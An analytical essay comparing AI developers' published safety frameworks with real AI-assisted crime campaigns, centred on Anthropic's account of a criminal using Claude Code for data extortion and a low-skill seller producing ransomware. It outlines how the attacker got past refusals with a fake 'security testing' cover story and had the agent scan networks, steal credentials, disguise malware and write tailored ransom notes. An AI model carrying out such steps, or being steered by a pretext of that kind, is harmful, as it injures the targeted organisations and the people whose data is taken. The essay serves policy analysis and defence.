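# Real AI-enabled attack campaigns that developers' threat models did not foresee

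## What AI developers expected misuse to look like

Large language models are programs that produce text and computer code on request. Commercial examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Gemini and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Customers can also use such models through coding agents, which write and run code and commands on their own. Between 2024 and 2026, criminals, North Korean workers and espionage groups used commercial models for extortion, fraud and break-ins to computer networks. The developers' published plans for dangerous uses of AI did not cover some of these activities. The developers had anticipated others, but from different people, with more capable models or in later years.

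Those plans are called frontier safety frameworks. In a framework, a company states publicly which AI abilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do when a model has them. The frameworks are dated, so anyone can check the claim that nobody foresaw a campaign by reading what the companies had published before it.

### From threat model to threshold

A framework is based on threat models, which are stated accounts of who might cause harm with an AI model, by what steps, with what help from the model, and how much harm would follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version effective 14 May 2025, lists nearly the same four parts: actors, attack pathways, "model capability bottlenecks" and types of harm. A bottleneck is the step at which an attacker without the model's help would get stuck or have to hire an expert.

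Developers base their thresholds on the bottlenecks. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) has staff identify the main paths by which a model could cause harm, then define each threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model needs for such a path to work. They also test models, setting the pass mark low enough to give a warning before a model reaches the threshold. In a biology example from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), experts divided the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and wrote tests of the sensitive knowledge at each stage. OpenAI treats high scores as a sign that the model has reached the threshold, and may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

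OpenAI makes its tests strict by running them on versions of a model that hardly ever refuse, with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. Anthropic likewise assumes that some users will get around a model's safety training. But the companies set thresholds and run tests only for routes to harm that somebody has already written down.

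To prevent this gap, Anthropic's policy required staff to make a compelling case that no unexamined threat model carried a substantial amount of risk. The natural reading, though, is that this requirement applied to each capability threshold. In mid-2025 the policy had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research, not for cyber attacks.

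Outsiders also see less of these threat models than the companies do. An internal committee approves OpenAI's threat models, but OpenAI publishes only a table of thresholds and associated risks. Anthropic keeps part of its list of worrying weapons-related abilities confidential. A developer may have listed a pathway internally without publishing it, so "not foreseen" can only mean "not foreseen in what the developer published".

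### The first cyber thresholds, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers cyber misuse in the most detail of the early texts. It sorts models into four levels. A Low model helps attackers only with work other than programming, such as translation, and cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an intrusion. A Medium model makes human operators much faster, for example by more than halving the time they need, at tasks such as turning a known software flaw into an attack, picking out valuable information, and lateral movement, which means moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. A High model works without human intervention, either developing valuable exploits (ways of taking advantage of a flaw) for well-defended targets or carrying out a whole operation from a detailed plan. A Critical model can produce working exploits for previously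 unknown flaws, called zero-days, across all software, or can devise and execute a novel attack given only a goal.

OpenAI's rules allowed it to release any model that scored Medium or lower after safeguards, including one that doubled the speed of a working intruder. OpenAI had considered this risk. In its rationale for Medium, it wrote that the speed-up would also reach low-level actors, possibly state ones, who buy their tools and rely on phishing and other known methods.

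Evidence about real users came two months later, in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Using information exchanged with Microsoft, OpenAI had closed the accounts of five groups: Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon (both linked to China), Crimson Sandstorm (Iran), Emerald Sleet (North Korea) and Forest Blizzard (Russia). They had mostly looked up public information, translated texts, searched for errors in code and run basic coding tasks. Charcoal Typhoon, for instance, researched companies and security tools. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such work. According to SecureWorld (2024), a trade publication, Microsoft also thought the groups gained little beyond what existing tools offered when they used AI for reconnaissance, social engineering, scripting and evading detection, though both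 companies expected the threat to grow.

These findings fitted the lower end of OpenAI's scale well. They were imperfect evidence about misuse in general, because OpenAI could report only on users it had identified and was assessing the danger of its own product. More important for what came later, the groups had used the models of early 2024 as reference works and coding assistants, so the findings had little bearing on models that could run commands themselves.

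Google's first framework, published in May 2024, had two cyber thresholds. A model would reach the autonomy level if it was capable of "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". Google noted that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, and that automation would make the attacks cheaper and possible at scale. A model would reach the enablement level if it let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, for example on critical national infrastructure.

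*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described new risks beyond those that present-day models posed. Google DeepMind planned to have the framework running by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize".

### The revisions of 2025

All three developers revised their texts in 2025, in different directions. In February, Google broadened its autonomy level. Under version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reached that level if attackers could use it to "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on weakly defended organisations, with full automation now only one example of how. A footnote gave the kinds of harm Google had in mind, including the deletion or theft of critical information. Such theft is the core of data extortion, in which a criminal steals files and demands money for not publishing them.

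In the same revision, however, Google removed amateurs from its cyber thresholds. It replaced the enablement level with an "uplift" level. Uplift means how much more an actor achieves with the model than without it. To reach this level, a model had to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. Google now described the people who would benefit as "fairly well-resourced threat actors".

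OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the Low and Medium levels because, it said, they had played no part in the company's preparedness work. This left two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. Critical kept roughly its old meaning, which required either zero-days in many hardened real-world critical systems or novel attacks on hardened targets by a model given only a goal. In describing the High risk, OpenAI named volume as a danger, since models could automate and multiply existing kinds of attack. It also wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe cybersecurity risks.

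*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique published when the revision was released or soon after, called the definition of High vague. It pointed to the word "automating", since AI might give human attackers an enormous boost well before it automated anything. The beta framework's Medium level would at least have recorded that kind of boost. After April 2025 no level did, unless one reads "including" in OpenAI's definition generously, as covering other ways of removing a bottleneck.

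Anthropic went less far than either. In its May 2025 policy, "Cyber Operations" was the only entry on a list of abilities that needed significant investigation. This covered models able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with novel zero-day exploit chains, complex malware (malicious software) and extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusions as examples. Anthropic promised to consult experts and run tests, possibly only after release, and said it did not yet know where to set a threshold or what safeguards should go with it. It also left open whether stronger safeguards would be needed, because defenders could use the same abilities.

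Two other passages in that policy touch on elements of the later campaigns but don't anticipate them. Anthropic tested whether its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. An intruder with a coding agent needs much the same ability, but Anthropic watched for it mainly as an early sign of automated AI research and of models that copy themselves. The policy also names criminal hacking groups, organised cybercrime and state programmes, but as attackers who might break into Anthropic and steal the model. To prevent such theft, the company prescribed detailed security threat modelling and recommended MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. It prescribed nothing comparable for the same groups using its models as paying customers.

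Google published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September 2025, the same month as the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic later disclosed. This version kept only one cyber threshold, for a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". It dropped the level for organisations with a limited security posture without explaining why. Thousands of small attacks might add up to severe expected harm, but the words "high impact" make it a strained reading to count them under the remaining threshold.

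Newer texts, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), have since replaced several of these. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated earlier models High in cyber and could no longer rule out Critical for its next one. Joint guidance on cyber also came late. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its first report applying frameworks to a single risk domain.

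### Fraud, the severe-harm floor and the usage policies

Under each framework, the developer tracks only risks whose potential harm reaches a certain size. The beta version of OpenAI's framework covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of many individuals. In 2025 OpenAI made the human threshold more specific, defining severe harm as the "death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic wrote of "catastrophic" harm and Google of "severe" harm, and neither gave a figure in its cyber wording.

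Hardly any single fraud or extortion scheme reaches such a floor. OpenAI did consider ordinary scams in its beta framework. A model as persuasive as typical human writing was rated Medium for persuasion, and OpenAI could still sell a model with that rating. OpenAI wrote that such a model would be a significant aid to "typical scams or spear phishers" (spear phishers send deceptive messages tailored to one victim), and that its effect on social engineering would resemble hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

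In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described the change as one about mass manipulation and disinformation, but the change also removed scams from the framework. Anthropic had also left persuasive models out of its own framework, explaining in a footnote that it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. In September 2025 Google instead added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which was also tied to harm at severe scale.

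The companies still banned fraud through usage policies, the terms that every customer accepts. Anthropic's policy forbade fraudulent or abusive practices, and the company enforced it with automated detection and by training models to refuse. OpenAI wrote that its safety measures covered many harms too small for the framework, and linked to its own misuse investigations. One of those, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), reported misuse that no threshold covered. Some apparently Chinese users were working on a surveillance operation, and others on anti-American articles in Spanish.

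A ban in a usage policy gives the company grounds to close an account after it notices misuse. A threat model with a threshold requires the company to assess before release whether a new model makes an attack easier, and to hold the model back if the safeguards fall short. Most of the conduct in the later campaigns broke the usage policies from the first day, but much of it was conduct that no developer had to test for beforehand.

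OpenAI said it set the floor high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The online critique of the 2025 revision, though harsh about other parts of it, partly defended this choice. It argued that small-scale misuse of a model served over the internet would probably happen, and be noticed, before large-scale misuse, and that the developer could then withdraw the model. This is a fair argument if the developer does notice and the large-scale harm resembles the small-scale harm, though it offers little to the victims of small-scale misuse.

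OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk included whether an outcome was "net new", meaning that nobody could have achieved it with the tools of 2021 at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost. One person using AI to do the work of a whole criminal team would easily meet this criterion, but the proceeds would be too small to meet the separate criterion for severity, so the risk would not be tracked.

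### Five assumptions

The frameworks share a picture of how an AI-assisted attack would go, which can be divided into five assumptions. The names below are descriptive labels that no developer uses. The evidence is better for some assumptions than for others.

The skill assumption is the belief that an attacker's own skill limits how sophisticated an attack can be. OpenAI came close to stating it in 2023, when it called the execution of a cyber attack "a scarce skill that is generally learned from experience" and described a model rated Medium as one that accelerates or stands in for a professional. In 2025, its example of a malicious user was again a professional hacker who automates and scales attacks. Google is the clear exception, because it considered an amateur attacker in 2024, though it later dropped that case. Developers held the assumption only about the models then on sale, not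 about all future models.

The adviser assumption is that the model gives advice or code while a person carries out the attack. OpenAI's two lower levels from 2023 depend on it. At Low, the model helps with odd jobs, and at Medium it raises "the productivity of operators". The February 2024 findings on state groups seemed to support the assumption. Every developer also described a model that acts on its own, in OpenAI's High level, Google's autonomy level and Anthropic's reference to orchestrating intrusions, but they treated this as a future development. In 2025, OpenAI listed the ability to run a long attack without human direction under research because the threat model was not yet mature enough for a threshold.

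The best-documented of the five assumptions is the hardest-step assumption, that danger begins when a model can do the technically hardest part of an attack, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems. In the beta framework, OpenAI justified its High level by the scarcity of exploits against hardened platforms, and dismissed weaker abilities to find flaws because attackers could already buy the results cheaply. The word "hardened" appears again in both of its 2025 cyber levels. Anthropic's examples start with zero-day chains. But OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that the harm lies less in finding a flaw than in using it against a target, and Google's autonomy level, which it later deleted, concerned easy victims from the start.

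The evidence that developers made the visible-intent assumption, that harmful use can be recognised from a single request, is partly inference. All three companies relied on refusal training, which works on the request in front of the model. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes models that refuse high-risk tasks and filters that block unsafe requests. But the list also includes monitoring "aggregate usage patterns", and Google had warned in 2024 that misuse could be hard to tell from beneficial use, so the developers knew that single requests can mislead. Still, it is fair to infer that most of the protection they described depended on judging individual requests.

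The last assumption is that attackers reach the model through their own accounts, which the developer can trace and ban. OpenAI's 2025 safeguards include permanent bans, identity checks "to enable traceability", and measures against banned users who open new accounts in bulk. The company would test them by seeing how many accounts its own testers could create undetected. The only evasive customers on the list are those who sign up again. It omits thieves who use an honest customer's account, in which case an identity check would confirm the wrong person. This omission suggests that OpenAI overlooked the case, but the company described the list as illustrative and incomplete.

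### Why the number of attempts matters

The expected harm from a type of attack is the number of actors multiplied by the attempts each one makes, the share of attempts that succeed, and the damage per success. Testing a model on difficult hacking tasks mainly helps estimate the share that succeed, but a model can also raise harm by increasing any of the other three.

The figures in the following table are invented for illustration. Two kinds of attack start with the same expected harm, and an AI model changes one quantity in each.

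| Invented figures | Few attackers, hard targets | Many attackers, soft targets |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 10 |
| Success rate | 5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected harm per year without the model | $100 million | $100 million |
| What the model changes | success rate doubles to 10% | attempts rise eightfold to 80 |
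| Expected harm per year with the model | $200 million | $800 million |

On hard targets, the model has become twice as good at the step that gets the most scrutiny under the frameworks, which adds $100 million of harm. On soft targets, it is no better at breaking in than a person was. It only saves time, but this lets each criminal try eight times as often, which adds $700 million of harm.

The result depends on the assumptions. Extra attempts may go to worse targets, and defenders may adapt. Even so, the success rate on soft targets would have to fall from 10% to 2.5% before the added harm from soft and hard targets became equal. But if a success against a hard target cost $500 million, the doubled success rate would add $1 billion in harm, and the hard targets would matter more. Concern about power grids and hospitals rests on damage figures of that kind, and the example does not refute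 it.

Even the larger total, $800 million, is 1/250 of $200 billion, the minimum for "hundreds of billions". A developer could accept every figure in the right-hand column and still not track the attack. Google's February 2025 level fitted that column best because it depended on the cost of attacking weak organisations, which limits how often a criminal can try.

### Three kinds of mismatch

"Not foreseen" can therefore mean several things that reflect differently on the developer. A pathway is absent if no published threat model or capability assessment describes it. For example, no cyber or persuasion level in these frameworks describes a person who holds an ordinary job under a false identity and has a model do the work. OpenAI had allowed for such gaps in 2023, when it called its list of risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to watch real misuse for categories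 to add.

A developer can also list a pathway but place it below the threshold for severe harm, as OpenAI's beta framework did with spear phishing. OpenAI foresaw this misuse and decided that it did not justify holding back a model. That judgement about priorities is open to dispute, but it was not a failure of imagination.

A pathway is misplaced if the developer listed it but expected it from another actor, a stronger model or a later date. In 2024, Google accurately described automated attacks on weakly defended organisations but expected them well after early 2025. In 2025, OpenAI described the automation of whole operations but wrote that its current models could not yet pose severe risks of that kind. Misplacement is a forecasting error, and it is the hardest of the three to establish because one has to show that the campaign did what the developer's text describes. For example, a partly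 automated intrusion into a poorly secured company does not prove that a model has reached a threshold defined by attacks on hardened targets.

One campaign can show more than one mismatch, as when an unskilled criminal does what a developer expected only of professionals, but the damage is far below the minimum the developer's framework covers. Whether a campaign counts as a mismatch also depends on which company's framework one consults, and which version. A cheap automated attack on a poorly defended organisation matched one of Google's thresholds in August 2025 but no longer did by October. If the attacker was using Claude, Google's threshold did not apply in either month, because each company's framework covers only its own models.

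## Data extortion run through a coding agent, 2025

On 27 August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations, steal their files and demand money for not releasing them. The operation, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin according to one passage of the report, but occasionally exceeded $500,000 according to another.

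Anthropic describes the targeting as opportunistic, with the attacker scanning for machines exposed to the internet and going after vulnerable organisations. The attacker does not seem to have singled out hospitals or churches. This kind of data extortion was already familiar, but it was new for the model to run many of the commands itself.

### The term "vibe hacking"

Anthropic presented the case as an example of "vibe hacking", a play on "vibe coding", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for describing a program in plain words and letting a model write it. Fortune (2026) points out that the model he named in that post was Anthropic's. "Vibe hacking" was already in use by 30 June 2025, when LeadDev published *"Vibe hacking" signals seismic shift for engineering leaders* (2025). LeadDev took the phrase from the Wired journalist Matthew Gault, who used it for AI-assisted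 attacks in general, in which novices and experts alike produce malware, phishing kits or ransomware scripts with little effort.

Anthropic uses "vibe hacking" more narrowly, for coding agents that "actively execute operations on victim networks". A beginner who has a model write a phishing kit is vibe hacking in Gault's sense but not in Anthropic's, because the model has only made a tool. An experienced hacker whose agent works its way through a hospital's network is vibe hacking in Anthropic's sense. Anthropic's definition depends on who carries out the intrusion, not on how much the person knows, although the term's resemblance to "vibe coding" easily suggests someone who cannot program.

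### One company's account

Almost every public fact about GTG-2002 comes from Anthropic, which could observe how the attacker used Claude but has not explained how much it could see of the victims' networks. Its full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" 17 organisations, while *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the shorter summary published with it, says the attacker "targeted" them. Some news coverage, including Gizmodo's *Chatbot's Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*, described all 17 as victims. Several did lose data, since Anthropic describes records taken from a defence contractor, a financial institution and health care providers, but nobody has published the number of successful intrusions.

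The reported dates also differ. In August Anthropic wrote of "the last month", and The Hacker News (2025) placed the operation in July. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, dated the company's findings to June. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months. The duration affects any claim about speed, because 17 organisations is about four a week over one month but little more than one a week over three.

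Gizmodo also called the scheme the most profitable AI-assisted crime to date but acknowledged that it was unclear how much the attacker extorted or how many firms paid, so the claim about profit is unsupported.

Anthropic's staff wrote the instruction file, progress summaries, "profit plan" and ransom note in the report as simulations for demonstration. Anthropic says the simulated ransom note was written after an analysis of files from the real operation. The simulations are reasonable evidence of the kinds of material the attacker and the model produced, but not of the exact wording or quality of the real versions.

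Anthropic declined to identify the victims. None seems to have come forward, and there is no sign of an arrest or of an independent technical analysis by a security firm. The Japan Times and the security expert Bruce Schneier both relied on Anthropic for their facts. In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, Schneier (2025) called the case "scary" and a significant improvement on what was possible a few years earlier. A commenter under his post suspected Anthropic of exaggerating its agent's role to make the product look impressive. The suspicion is fair, but Anthropic was also admitting that its safeguards had failed to stop a criminal from using the product against hospitals.

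### The five phases

Before the intrusions, the attacker gave Claude Code a standing instruction file, which the agent uses as background for every request. It contained the attacker's preferred working methods, a scheme for ranking targets, and a cover story that the work was contracted security testing. The attacker ran the agent on Kali Linux, an operating system that security testers use. In Anthropic's simulated version of the file, the attacker also asks for replies in Russian, but that is weak evidence of nationality. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, would say only that the campaign appeared to come from an individual outside the United States, Gizmodo reported.

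Anthropic divides what followed into five phases. In the first phase, Claude Code looked for targets by scanning thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff reach an organisation's network from outside. It identified vulnerable ones and wrote scripts that sorted the results by country and type of technology. The attacker set the aim and the methods. One simulated summary lists companies the operation had abandoned before concentrating on a government financial institution, so either the attacker or the model was choosing among the results, but it is unclear which.

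During entry, Claude Code scanned the internal networks, located the servers that control user accounts and hold databases, and extracted several sets of login details. It also advised the attacker during the intrusion on gaining higher privileges and moving laterally. The attacker appears to have supplied the initial access in at least some cases. A simulated summary includes the phrase "supplied access details", and Anthropic wrote in November that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs. Anthropic did not explain whether the attacker bought that access, stole it, or obtained it through the scanning in the first phase.

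Next, Claude Code altered an existing program for carrying hidden network traffic so that antivirus software would not recognise it. It then wrote new code for the same job. When early attempts failed, it produced alternatives. The attacker asked for malicious programs that would pass as legitimate software, and presumably told Claude Code when something did not work, although Anthropic describes no such exchange.

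In the fourth phase, Claude Code extracted social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by American arms-export rules. It organised thousands of individual records by how the attacker could make money from them. This work is mostly reading, so a language model is well suited to it. It had been an obstacle for a lone criminal, because a stolen file server may hold far more text than one person can read before the victim notices. The attacker's role is hardest to identify in this phase, because Anthropic says Claude even decided which data to take.

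For the extortion, Claude Code wrote a separate note for each victim, with exact financial figures, the number of employees and threats that referred to regulations in the victim's industry. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew with delay, and appeared on victims' machines at startup. The attacker must have handled any later steps, such as answering victims and collecting payment, but Anthropic reports nothing about them.

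### Setting the ransom without encryption

A higher demand brings an extortionist more money if the victim pays, but it makes payment less likely. The best demand is the one that maximizes the amount multiplied by the chance of payment. To estimate it, the extortionist needs to know roughly what the victim can afford and what publication of the data would cost them.

The stolen files contained evidence of what the victim could pay and which disclosures would hurt it. In the simulated profit plan, the model starts with the organisation's budget, cash holdings, investments and endowment. It then lists information that would be damaging if released, such as salaries by department and the names and giving histories of donors. It uses this to propose four options, which are to demand money from the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, blackmail individual donors, or try the organisation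 first and use the other options if that fails. The plan gives sums for the options and, for direct extortion, an estimated probability of success. The simulated ransom note, written for a defence contractor, demands a six-figure sum and presents it as a fraction of what the company would lose through cancelled contracts, fines and lawsuits.

A hypothetical example shows how much such an analysis could be worth. Suppose three victims would pay at most $100,000, $300,000 and $600,000. An attacker who doesn't know these limits and demands the same sum from all three can collect at most $600,000, either from two victims at $300,000 each or from the richest alone. An attacker who works out each limit from the victims' stolen accounts can collect $1 million, two thirds more, without any better hacking.

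This assumes that the model's estimates were right, and nobody has published evidence that they were. Estimating a probability of success would require data on earlier victims, and Anthropic does not say where the model could have obtained any. In GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November, Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. The same fault in a profit plan would have led to demands that were more than victims could pay or lower than they needed to be.

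In traditional ransomware attacks, criminals encrypt the victim's files and sell the key. The GTG-2002 attacker instead threatened to publish stolen data. Anthropic does not explain why, but the attacker probably did not lack the access needed for encryption, because one simulated summary lists encrypting the whole infrastructure and destroying the backups among the things the attacker could now do. One likely reason is that an organisation with good backups can recover from encryption without paying, but backups do not help once patient records are public. Another is that the attacker did not have to build and test encryption software or provide keys that actually restored the files. A third is that knowing exactly what was stolen helps most when threatening to publish it, and the model made that easier to work out.

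Some outlets nevertheless called it a ransomware campaign, including Tech Edition in *Anthropic warns hackers exploited its Claude AI chatbot for large-scale ransomware* (2025). The confusion is understandable, since a threatening screen at start-up looks much like ransomware to the victim.

### Was Claude Code an adviser or an operator?

GTG-2002 is hard to reconcile with the adviser assumption, in which a person carries out the attack. Claude Code executed commands to scan networks and extract login details and data, and Anthropic described it as both a technical consultant and an active operator. Klein went further in an interview with The Verge, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" (quoted by OODA Loop).

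By November Anthropic was describing GTG-2002 more modestly. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in GTG-1002, and contrasted this with GTG-2002, in which humans had remained ["very much in the loop directing operations"]. Each description suited its occasion, since GTG-2002 was Anthropic's most striking finding in August and a point of comparison for a newer case in November. The phase-by-phase account in the August report is more useful than either summary. In it, Claude Code sometimes "extracted" and "scanned" on its own, and sometimes "assisted" or gave "guidance".

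Running an attack's commands is different from directing it, which makes these statements easier to reconcile. The model ran many of the commands, while the person chose the goal, supplied the methods and remained present. Anthropic says Claude made some of the decisions, such as which files to take and how much to demand, but an attacker who reads a proposal and lets it go ahead has also made a decision. In one simulated summary, the attacker has switched off the agent's requests for confirmation, which suggests that many steps went ahead unreviewed. Anthropic published no logs, request rates or estimate of the human share of the work for GTG-2002, so outsiders cannot tell how often the attacker intervened.

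The assumption that a model would act only as an adviser was therefore wrong about who ran the commands but fairly accurate about who directed the attack. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, the case would fall somewhere between Medium and High. The instruction file resembled the detailed plan that a High model works from, but a human was still involved.

A test of how well a model answers questions about hacking measures its value as an adviser, but misses much of the value of an agent that can try something on a live network, read the error message and try something else.

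Few criminals used Claude this way at the time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the users, 560, had developed malware with the model's help, but only 54, or 6.5 percent, had used Claude for lateral movement. The sample leaves out banned accounts on which Anthropic had too little detail, so the shares may not hold for all misuse. Still, most of these users were preparing attacks they would carry out by other means. Even to them, Claude was somewhat more than an adviser, because 80 percent had misused Claude Code, which can build and run a tool as well as explain it.

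### How skilled was the attacker?

Anthropic called the attacker behind GTG-2002 "a sophisticated cybercriminal", but press reports often presented the campaign as the work of an amateur. James (2025) reported in Entrepreneur that the hackers had automated sophisticated attacks "using little technical knowledge", and Tech Edition linked the 17 targets to people with little or no expertise.

The error most likely arose because Anthropic published several cases in one report, with key findings at the front that cover all of them together. One of the other cases, GTG-5004, concerned a ransomware seller with only basic coding skills. Anthropic also encouraged the misreading. Although the actor in GTG-2002 was sophisticated, Anthropic wrote in its discussion of that case that the usual assumptions about an actor's sophistication and an attack's complexity "no longer hold when AI can provide instant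 expertise".

The best evidence of the attacker's skill is the instruction file. The simulated version covers how to connect, find user accounts and collect login details, and includes a seven-step checklist for each new network and more advanced methods for use once inside. Whoever wrote it knew the order of steps in an intrusion, but the attacker could have copied the contents from a public guide or had a model draft them. The attacker also depended on Claude to repair broken tools and to find new disguises when antivirus software caught the old ones. No published evidence shows whether this person could have done everything alone, given enough time.

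The most plausible explanation seems to be Klein's, quoted by OODA Loop, that one sophisticated individual with an agent can now carry out an operation that would have required a team of sophisticated actors. A criminal team has more working hours than one person, and its members can specialise, with one writing malware, another reading the stolen accounts and a third composing the threats. Claude Code took over much of that labour. In terms of expected harm, it raised the number of attempts one attacker could make, but there is no clear sign that it let the attacker do things far beyond their understanding.

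So GTG-2002 is weak evidence against the skill assumption. The low-skilled criminals in Anthropic's other cases are a better test. GTG-2002 does undermine the related expectation that a person working alone can handle only a few victims at a time, but this depends on there having been only one attacker. Klein said that the campaign "appeared" to come from an individual, while OODA Loop wrote of a "cybercrime ring" and BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* of "hackers".

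### Below the severe-harm floor

On Anthropic's figures, the harm from GTG-2002 was far below the level that frameworks track. If all 17 organisations had each paid $500,000, the attacker would have received $8.5 million, less than one part in 20,000 of $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's floor. Ransom is a poor measure of harm, because victims also pay for investigation and repair, and patients whose records leak get no compensation whether or not the hospital pays. But even if the true damage were twenty times the ransom, it would be under a thousandth of the floor.

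An attacker who hit 17 organisations every month for a year, with every victim paying $500,000, would take $102 million. Reaching the $200 billion floor would require nearly 2,000 such attackers. That is an extreme assumption, so this kind of crime could grow a great deal and still fall short of the floor.

The mismatch was therefore mainly in how much priority Anthropic gave this kind of attack. Its usage policy banned the conduct, but no threshold covered it. Anthropic had promised to investigate "sophisticated destructive" attacks, but this one fit that description poorly because the attacker stole data and, as far as Anthropic reported, destroyed nothing.

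Another possible reading is that the pathway was foreseen but arrived earlier than expected. GTG-2002 closely resembles the cheap attacks on weakly defended organisations that Google had predicted for a later date, though the attacker used another company's model. *Anthropic's Claude AI reportedly used in 'vibe hacking' scheme* (Brisbin, 2025) reports a similar point from the technology commentator Omar Gallaga, who said that experts had warned of vibe hacking but had not believed it was possible yet. He was summarising unnamed people, so this is weak evidence.

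The argument from timing is weaker than the argument from priority. A person was directing the operation, nobody outside Anthropic knows how well the victims had defended themselves, and no one has published how much money or time the attacker saved. The public evidence doesn't establish that Google's phrase "drastically reduce the cost" describes this operation, though it may well do so.

The hardest-step assumption is less accurate here. Anthropic reports no use of a previously unknown flaw in GTG-2002. The simulated files refer to old weaknesses, recently published ones and passwords, and the intrusions began from access that the attacker already had. Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast on North Korean hackers, told the BBC that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves" and that many ransomware intrusions still rely on phishing and on the search for software flaws. He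 was cautioning against exaggeration, but his remark also describes how GTG-2002 could do damage without the model having to do anything technically new.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. It also worked on a classifier, an automated screening tool, for this type of activity, and added a second detection method to its routine enforcement. Anthropic "began developing" the classifier according to its full August report, but had already developed it according to the August summary. It shared technical indicators, which help others recognise the same attacker, with partners according to the report and with the authorities according to the summary. Neither account of the case mentions a warning to the affected organisations, though Anthropic may have warned them privately. In November, it did report notifying the targets of GTG-1002.

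Anthropic has not published an explanation of why Claude Code wrote the ransom notes. The cover story of authorised testing can explain why it scanned networks and collected passwords, because genuine testers do both, but it does not easily explain the notes. A request for a letter that threatens to sell donors' details is plainly harmful, so the visible-intent assumption should have held there if it holds anywhere. The attacker may have disguised those requests too, or the refusal training may have failed deep into a long session.

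The assumption that attackers use their own accounts caused no reported problems in this case. Anthropic found and closed the accounts, and it has not reported that the attacker returned. The assumption failed in 2026, when affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used stolen AI accounts.

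## Attackers with little skill: ransomware for sale and mass break-ins

Anthropic's August 2025 report that disclosed GTG-2002 also described a much less capable criminal, tracked as GTG-5004 and based in the United Kingdom, who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it to other criminals. In this business, known as ransomware as a service, a developer supplies the malicious program and the customers carry out the attacks.

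GTG-5004 had been active on dark web forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware program alone cost $400. An $800 package added a web console for managing victims and the means to control infected machines. A separate tool for hiding Windows programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. GTG-5004 claimed the products were for education and research while advertising them on criminal forums.

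Anthropic wrote that the seller did not appear capable of programming the encryption, working with Windows internals or fixing faults without Claude's help. The ransomware improved in stages as the seller kept directing Claude. The first versions had basic encryption and concealment, later ones made analysis and file recovery harder, and the latest added ways to deliver the program and control it remotely.

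These grounds are reasonable, but they are better evidence of what the seller asked for than of what the seller could do. In the same report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows internals well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code, so heavy use of a model doesn't show whether someone is a beginner or an expert who wants to save time. An inability to fix simple faults would be stronger evidence of low skill, but Anthropic published none of the seller's exchanges with Claude, not even in the simulated form it used for GTG-2002. The screenshots it published show forum advertisements.

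Anthropic names no buyers, victims or attacks. It calls the ransomware "capable" based on technical analysis, but does not report that any customer used it successfully. Samples of the Russian-speaking developer's malware, by contrast, appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic took this as a sign of possible use against real targets. It reports nothing similar for GTG-5004, whose account it banned.

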